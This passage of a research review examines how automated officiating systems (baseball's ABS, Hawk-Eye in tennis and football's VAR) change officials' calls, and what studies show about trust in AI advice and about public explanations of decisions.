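All the umpires started working under ABS at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. MLB planned four games in 2026 at parks that lacked the equipment, which is far too few for a comparison. Anything else that changed between 2025 and 2026 could have contributed to the difference.

MLB also rewrote the definition of the strike zone to match the system, as NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone* explains. Umpires would have had reason to move their boundaries even if no player could challenge their calls. The researchers' model allowed for differences between the old and new zones, but no model can separate the effects of a new rule and a new form of enforcement introduced on the same day.

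An earlier change may also still have been taking effect. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* reports that in 2025 MLB cut the leeway it gave umpires in grading their calls, from two inches on either side of the zone's edge to three quarters of an inch. Umpires called fewer strikes at the edges within the first month. Their overall accuracy reached a record 92.83% that season, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. The forecast for 2026 may have been too low on accuracy, because a straight line through eleven seasons gives little weight to a change in the last one.

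Even if ABS caused all the changes, the records wouldn't show what the animation contributed, because every challenge normally ends with both a ruling and an animation. When the scoreboard can't show the animation, an operator tells the umpire the result. Those rulings would be a natural comparison if there were enough of them.

In the version of the display that Wang and colleagues describe, umpires see how far a pitch missed the strike zone only when it was a ball. They therefore saw the distance after wrongly calling a strike, but not after wrongly calling a ball. Their calls shifted more clearly after wrongly called balls, so they don't seem to have needed the distance to adjust. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of mistake may also differ in other ways.

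### Line calls in tennis

Tennis officials have worked under a similar system since 2006, when the men's professional tour began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path, decides each challenge. A screen shows the path and the landing point to the players, officials and crowd.

*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches at tournaments without challenges and 589 at tournaments with them. Hawk-Eye was already recording every bounce at the earlier tournaments, those without challenges, which provided a baseline. The recordings didn't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the rally went on, the officials must have called it in. The researchers then matched the recordings to the official records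 of challenges and checked the matching against video.

The table shows the change in mistakes after allowing for speed, score and the type of tournament. A tennis ball is 67 mm across, and Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm.

| Balls | Mistakes without challenges | Change with challenges |
|---|---|---|
| All, within 100 mm of the line | 13.6% | −1.1 points (could be chance) |
| Serves, within 100 mm | 13.7% | None |
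| Other shots, within 100 mm | 13.6% | −2.3 points |
| Serves, within 20 mm | 31.9% | +7.3 points |
| Other shots, within 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 points (could be chance) |

When the ball landed between 20 and 100 mm from the line, officials' mistake rate fell by about two percentage points on both serves and other shots. But they had trouble with serves that landed almost on the line. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were already near the limit of what they could see on these serves, so trying harder couldn't help much.

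On the closest calls, the kind of mistake officials made changed. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, they were 8.6 percentage points more likely to call it in by mistake, and when it landed up to 20 mm inside, they were 4.1 points less likely to call it out by mistake. About half of these balls landed on each side, so officials made roughly two more mistakes in every 100 of the closest calls.

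In the terms of the baseball model, officials moved their boundary outward when calls could be challenged. Without challenges, they judged 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line to be in, although 51.6% were. With challenges, they judged 49% to be in, and 51.1% were. The proportion of "in" calls came close to the true proportion, but the calls became slightly less accurate, so a league that monitored only the proportion would have seen an improvement.

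Officials had a reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball in to wrongly calling it out. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the challenger gets the point, which is the correct result. But a wrong out call stops a rally that can't be resumed. The umpire must then guess whether the opponent would have reached the ball, and either award the point or order a replay, which often infuriates one player.

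Almog and colleagues built this into a model of how officials value each result. A correct call is worth 1, a wrong call that stands is worth 0, and a wrong call that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + *c*. If *c* is 0, officials care only that the right result is reached, and might even take less care because the machine will fix their mistakes. If *c* is −1, the embarrassment of being overruled cancels out the relief of having the mistake fixed. Below −1, officials would rather the mistake stood than be corrected.

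Suppose players challenge 40% of wrong "out" calls and *c* is −1.5. A wrong "out" call is then worth 0.4 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.2 on average, instead of 0. The gap between a right and a wrong call grows from 1 to 1.2, so the official has more reason to avoid calling balls out.

For balls within 20 mm of the line, if the penalty *c* is set to −1 for wrong "in" calls, its estimated value for wrong "out" calls is between −1 and about −3. The main estimate is that officials cared twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out once Hawk-Eye could overrule them, although elsewhere in the paper the penalty for the most shameful mistake rises by just over 37%. The researchers inferred the penalty by fitting a model to the officials' calls, without asking them how they felt, so it could include annoyance at the arguments as well as shame.

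The tennis study shares some of the baseball study's weaknesses. Only seven tournaments had no challenges, and these were a different mix of events from the others and nearly all took place earlier. The researchers also couldn't tell one official's calls from another's, because the chair umpire may overrule a line judge before any player challenges. But the shift built up over more than a year, as officials gained experience with challenges. If baseball umpires adapt at that speed, five months of data from 2026 may cover only the beginning of the change.

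Baseball umpires have less reason to prefer one kind of mistake, because play has normally stopped and ABS can usually correct either a wrong ball or a wrong strike. This could be why their calls moved towards the machine's zone instead of towards the less troublesome mistake. In football, as in tennis, one kind of mistake is harder to correct. An assistant referee who wrongly flags for offside ends an attack that no review can restore, while officials can still disallow a goal after a missed offside. So assistants have had good reason to delay their flags.

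### Every pitch in Korea

The Korea Baseball Organization, a professional league, went further in 2024 and let ABS rule on every pitch. Umpires there don't make a first call, so the system can't change how they judge pitches. Players, however, have found its rulings useful. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* describes teams passing pitch locations from the dugout to the field, using hand signals or a board with nine numbered squares, to help players learn the edges of the machine's strike zone.

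MLB has tried to keep players from learning a pitch's location while they decide whether to challenge a call. It delays its own location data and the broadcast's strike-zone box, and it bars clubs from using their own ball-tracking systems. An umpire can refuse a challenge if they think the dugout or another player helped with it.

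## Trust in the advice and in the official

Pitch records show that umpires' calls moved towards the machine's strike zone in 2026, but not whether the umpires trust the machine. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but people often act differently from what they say. Players, coaches and spectators don't make the call, so an explanation can affect only whether they accept the call and how they behave afterwards.

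### What people say and what they do

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer 30 two-choice reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser by text message. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, although the instructions didn't say so. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation, so they knew how often the adviser had been wrong.

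In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued against the student's first answer. Students in this group switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. When then asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. The conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, about as long as a referee's trip to the monitor.

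Part of the gap comes from the design. The fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about, and people can distrust an adviser in general and still have nothing better to go on. A VAR who doubts a foul system but can't see the contact on any replay would be in the same position.

In an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, *Show me the evidence* (2026), the correlation between people's trust in the system and their tendency to follow it was 0.425. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 0.425² ≈ 18% of the differences in following. Suppose both scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random. The one who reports more trust will also follow the system more often with probability

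1/2 + arcsin(0.425) ÷ π ≈ 0.64,

where a coin toss would give 0.5. A league that surveyed its VARs to find out who leans on the system would often pick the wrong person.

People who trusted the system less also used the underlying evidence more, and one said they had to check its claims because they didn't trust it. If officials behave the same way, they may check the system less often when a league adds explanations and trust scores rise.

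*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar mismatch among students choosing between AI systems and human experts. The students doubted the AI systems, which they said invented facts, reasoned shallowly and were weak at mathematics. They still relied on the AI systems more than on the experts, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person.

Researchers therefore need more than one measure of trust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends combining questionnaires, interviews and observed reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adds that attitude scales and observed behaviour are poor substitutes for each other.

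| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How far officials say they believe in the system | What they would do with seconds to decide |
| Interview | Why they believe or doubt it | How common those reasons are |
| Share of recommendations followed | What they do | Whether they believed the advice or had no alternative |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | Whether they follow the right recommendations | Why they follow them |

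Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings as well as objective measures. Researchers still use the word "trust" loosely. For example, Jones and colleagues write that people "trusted" an adviser when they mean that people adopted its answer.

### What officials say about the technology

Most research on officials' attitudes concerns video review, where the adviser is a colleague. Protschky and colleagues asked about AI directly, in interviews with 16 referees and officials from the Bundesliga and European football's governing body. They found that trust in the technology, compatibility with refereeing protocols and respect for the referee's autonomy mattered for successful support. These findings cover how a system should fit into the job, but not whether it should show a line, a sentence or a past case.

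The three Chinese referees who rated explanations for Meng and colleagues noted that GPT-4o wrote fluently but often invented plausible-sounding rules. So an explanation has to cite the Laws correctly before its style matters to a referee.

The interviewees' concern for autonomy suggests that some officials fear losing authority, but there is more evidence of other people questioning their authority. Laumer and Schwehn (2025), in *Under Review*, used public data to study how fans, coaches, players and the media see VAR, and how those views may threaten referees' sense of their own role, but they didn't ask the referees. *Psychological Dimensions of AI Implementation in Taekwondo* found that coaches and athletes accepted AI when it made things more visible or efficient, and resisted it when it seemed to displace human authority.

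Review technology is supposed to reassure fans, but referees may like it more than fans do. *The evaluation of the video assistant referee* (2023) is based on 1,442 questionnaires from German football fans and current or former referees, and the referees rated VAR more highly. The respondents chose to take part, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

A 2024 MLB survey, which Wang and colleagues report, found that 54% of baseball players and coaches preferred the challenge system, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% preferred full automation. Among fans the shares were 47%, 30% and 23%. The attitude of umpires is unclear, but league executives said that some would rather have full automation than challenges. Full automation would spare them the public corrections that tennis officials seem to have disliked so much, though the preference seems odd for people worried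 about their authority.

### What referees do at the monitor

Football referees rarely reject a video assistant referee's (VAR's) advice once they have gone to the monitor. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, reviewed reports of 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021/22 to 2024/25, in which VARs sent the referee to the monitor 250 times. In five cases the referee hadn't seen the incident and so had made no call. In the other 245, referees changed their call 233 times (95%) and kept it 12 times.

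The season, score, crowd size, time and whether the incident concerned the home team had no detectable effect on the outcome. But only 12 calls were kept, so the study could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

In these matches, referees changed 95% of the calls that VARs recommended they review. That puts *p* in Mungan's model, the chance that an alerted referee keeps the call, at about 0.05, so a VAR who recommends a review can expect the call to change. The 95% doesn't measure trust or over-reliance. VARs are supposed to intervene only when the call is clearly wrong, so a referee who changed nearly every call could be following nearly perfect advice.

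Who gives the advice may matter too. Walker and colleagues cite a study of the Dutch top division in which younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to dismiss their recommendations. An AI system has no rank, so a referee would have to judge it by its record or its reputation.

The Premier League's published verdicts should soon make it possible to measure how much referees over-rely on the VAR. This season the league is publishing the findings of its Key Match Incidents panel, which it says consists of three former players or coaches, one league representative and one from Pro Ref, the body that runs refereeing in England. The panel votes on the referee's call and then on what the VAR did. An outsider could count how many of the interventions the panel thought wrong the referee had accepted. With about 60 monitor reviews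 a season, collecting enough cases would probably take several seasons.

### Reasons that come after the call

The panel's reasons appear too long after the match to help the referee with that call, but they can still be useful to other people. In the first round of 2026/27, a Crystal Palace defender challenged an Everton player in the penalty area and the officials gave no penalty. The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026) states that an offside offence came first and that the challenge should otherwise have been a penalty. A coach who heard only "no penalty" might have told defenders that such challenges were safe.

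An explanation shown after the official has decided also can't anchor that decision, and it can be longer than the few words an official could read during a review.

Football has gradually made more of these reasons public. In a 2019 statement, the Premier League promised that screens would name the possible offence during a check, for example "Possible Handball". IFAB's protocol barred showing clips in the stadium until the referee had decided, and barred direct audio from the officials to fans. In 2023 the Premier League first let the public hear match officials' conversations, played over the footage after the event. Its *Match Officials Mic'd Up* continued this in 2025/26, with the stated aim of showing fans how officials reach decisions. Referees now also announce the outcome of some reviews in the stadium. Walker and colleagues date the start of these announcements to 2025/26, while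 the law firm Pinsent Masons dates it to a season earlier.

For 2026/27 the league has also promised to publish direct quotes from referees and VARs when these help to clarify a decision, including a VAR's reasons for not intervening (Pinsent Masons, *Referees abuse risk attaches to greater VAR transparency, experts warn*, 2026). Sport Resolutions (2026) reports that broadcasters will also air sound from the referee's head-mounted camera shortly after one or two incidents in each round of matches. The camera will be used at about 45 televised matches, up from 20 last season. But IFAB's rules still exclude sound from incidents that go to the VAR, so viewers won't hear the conversations that cause most of the arguments. The league reportedly wants IFAB to relax the rule.

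Katy Bourne, a brand-protection specialist at Pinsent Masons, welcomes the extra insight but warns that it may increase the abuse aimed at referees. Bourne's colleague Dom White says information can reduce the speculation that has fuelled abuse but can also draw more scrutiny to an individual official. Neither offers data, and the firm sells a tool for monitoring online abuse, which Bourne recommends in the same article. The concern is still reasonable, because a quote ties a disputed reason to one person, whereas the panel publishes its vote counts without saying who voted which way.

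### What a review does to the referee's reputation

An early experiment suggests that a review can make people think worse of referees, though leagues hope that reviews and reasons will do the opposite. Behavioral Scientist's *How Soccer's Video Assistant Referee (VAR) Influences Belief in Human Referees' Competence* (2018) describes the experiment, in which American adults from an online panel watched three penalty incidents from the 2018 World Cup.

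A control group first judged the clips. More than 70% considered one clip a penalty and another not a penalty, so the researcher treated these two as clear. The group split about evenly on the third. Other participants then watched the same clips and imagined that the referee had either made a single decision or used VAR to confirm or overturn an initial decision. They rated the referee and the decision.

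| Incident | What the referee did | How people rated the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right at once, no VAR | More competent; VAR brought no improvement |
| Clear | Wrong at first, then corrected | Better than leaving the mistake, but still negative |
| Ambiguous | Overturned the call | Less competent, whichever call was right |
| Ambiguous | Confirmed the call | The only use of VAR that might help the referee |

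After ambiguous incidents, people were also less willing to recommend a referee who had used VAR for a future match.

Real referees who go to the monitor overturn their call 95% of the time. If the finding holds, most of these reviews lower the referee's standing somewhat, even when the new call is better. This could make officials reluctant to accept a correction, although there is little sign of that in the Premier League figures.

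The evidence is weak. The article gives no sample size or effect sizes, and the research hadn't been peer reviewed. "Clear" meant that most of an online panel agreed, not that referees did. The participants also imagined the review and heard no reason for it, so the study doesn't show whether an announcement would have softened their judgment. It would be inexpensive to repeat the study with half of the participants hearing a referee's recorded explanation, which would test whether explanations soften the judgment, as leagues now assume.

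### Does more precision bring more trust?

Football had more measurement than ever at the 2026 World Cup, but many decisions were still disputed. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026), in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*, describe three disputes from one weekend of quarter-finals. In England's 2–1 win over Norway, officials disallowed a Norwegian goal for an earlier foul and allowed an English goal although the ball seemed to have hit an overhead cable. For the second decision, FIFA cited the contact sensor in the ball. In Argentina's win over Switzerland, a decision involving VAR led to a second yellow card for the Swiss forward Breel Embolo.

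A sensor could settle only the dispute about the cable. The other two were about how to judge a challenge, or when the VAR should step in. The complaint about second yellow cards changed after the rules did. In February, when a Juventus player was sent off for minimal contact with an Inter opponent, the complaint was that the rules prevented a VAR review. By June, VARs could review second yellow cards, as NPR's *Referees at the World Cup have new rules to whistle during games* (2026) reports. In July, the complaint was about a decision that VARs had helped to make.

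A management researcher argues in Stuff that precision can raise expectations faster than it reduces ambiguity. Fans who see an offside measured in centimetres may expect the same certainty about a tackle. In *AI is coming to Olympic judging*, Standaert (2026) similarly suggests that legitimacy and cultural values may matter as much as accuracy in plans to support figure-skating judges with AI. UEFA has responded to arguments about when a VAR should intervene with its Clear Line website, which uses more than 100 clips to explain the threshold to players, coaches, fans and journalists (*UEFA's 'Clear Line' Platform Tackles VAR Confusion*, 2026).

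A fourth World Cup dispute, in June, was less about judgment than about missing information. A penalty in Qatar's match against Switzerland appeared to depend on an offside check, but the usual graphic was never shown. Fans and commentators said this made them distrust the technology. FIFA later said the check had been done properly and a technical fault had stopped the graphic. If so, the measurement was as good as usual and only the explanation was missing. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that spectators' trust depends on the graphic at least as much as on the measurement.

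A baseball study had a similar result. Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 fans who had no access to official performance figures for ABS, yet one called it "99% accurate" and another thought its margin of error "very slim". They credited the ten-second animation for this confidence. One said it could show a single seam of the ball clipping the zone, finer detail than the cameras can reliably measure. So precision, or the appearance of it, did win the fans' trust on a question that has a measurable answer. The fans came from the researchers' own social networks and had seen only the system's first trials in major-league games.

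The Stuff article cites research in which people lose confidence in algorithms that make mistakes, even ones that perform well overall. Jones and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that people rely less on a system after seeing it fail but don't abandon it. Students whose adviser was right half the time chose its answer over their own in 77% of cases in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. On the fifth question, where they were less sure of themselves, they followed it 80% of the time.

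In another of their experiments, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). Having a patchy record instead of a good one made a bigger difference for the AI advisers, which fits the research on abandoned algorithms, but people were more inclined to follow them to begin with.

All of this depended on students being told the right answers. Without that feedback, they followed an always-wrong adviser at least as often as an always-right one (48% against 38%). Spectators get such feedback only on gross errors, not on an offside line that is 2 centimetres out.

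### Accountability and persuasion

The argument for publishing reasons is that others can then hold officials to them. Each reason includes a fact and a rule, and anyone with the footage can dispute either. Over a season, clubs can also check whether officials apply the same reason to similar incidents. Knowing this may make officials more careful, and spectators who still disagree with a decision at least know what they disagree with.

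But a good reason can make a contestable call look settled. When the adviser in Jones and colleagues' study argued for its answer to the final question, students adopted that answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true. The difference could easily be chance. Experiments with people making decisions have found much the same when explanations accompany wrong advice. Spectators are probably easier to persuade than officials, since certified referees caught GPT-4o inventing rules but most spectators couldn't. Even the offside animation, which *X-VARS* praises for its "undeniable clarity", doesn't show its margin of error.

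A league therefore can't judge whether an explanation holds officials to account by how persuasive it is. The explanation should give people a way to find out that the call was wrong, and it should admit doubt. The most instructive example so far came from a human panel. Late in Brighton's match against Aston Villa in August 2026, the referee gave no penalty when John McGinn caught an opponent without playing the ball, and the VAR did not intervene. The panel voted 4–1 that the referee was wrong and 3–2 that the VAR was right not to intervene, and the league published both counts with the reasons. Brighton supporters who read them may still be angry, but they can see that the panel recognised the problem.

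Split votes like this are rare. The panel was unanimous on 27 of the 29 incidents in that first list, whereas the referees in the Liège study, who judged alone, were seldom unanimous. Many of the panel's incidents were routine handball appeals or offsides. Its members also discuss each clip before they vote, which may hide some doubt. Two of the five represent the league and the refereeing body, which together choose the incidents on the list.

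If an AI system explained its calls to the public, the league could show the same kind of doubt by having several versions of the system, or several referees, judge the incident separately and then publishing how they split. The league could also print each reason given on the day next to the panel's later verdict, so that readers could count how often the panel rejected a call that had come with a confident explanation.
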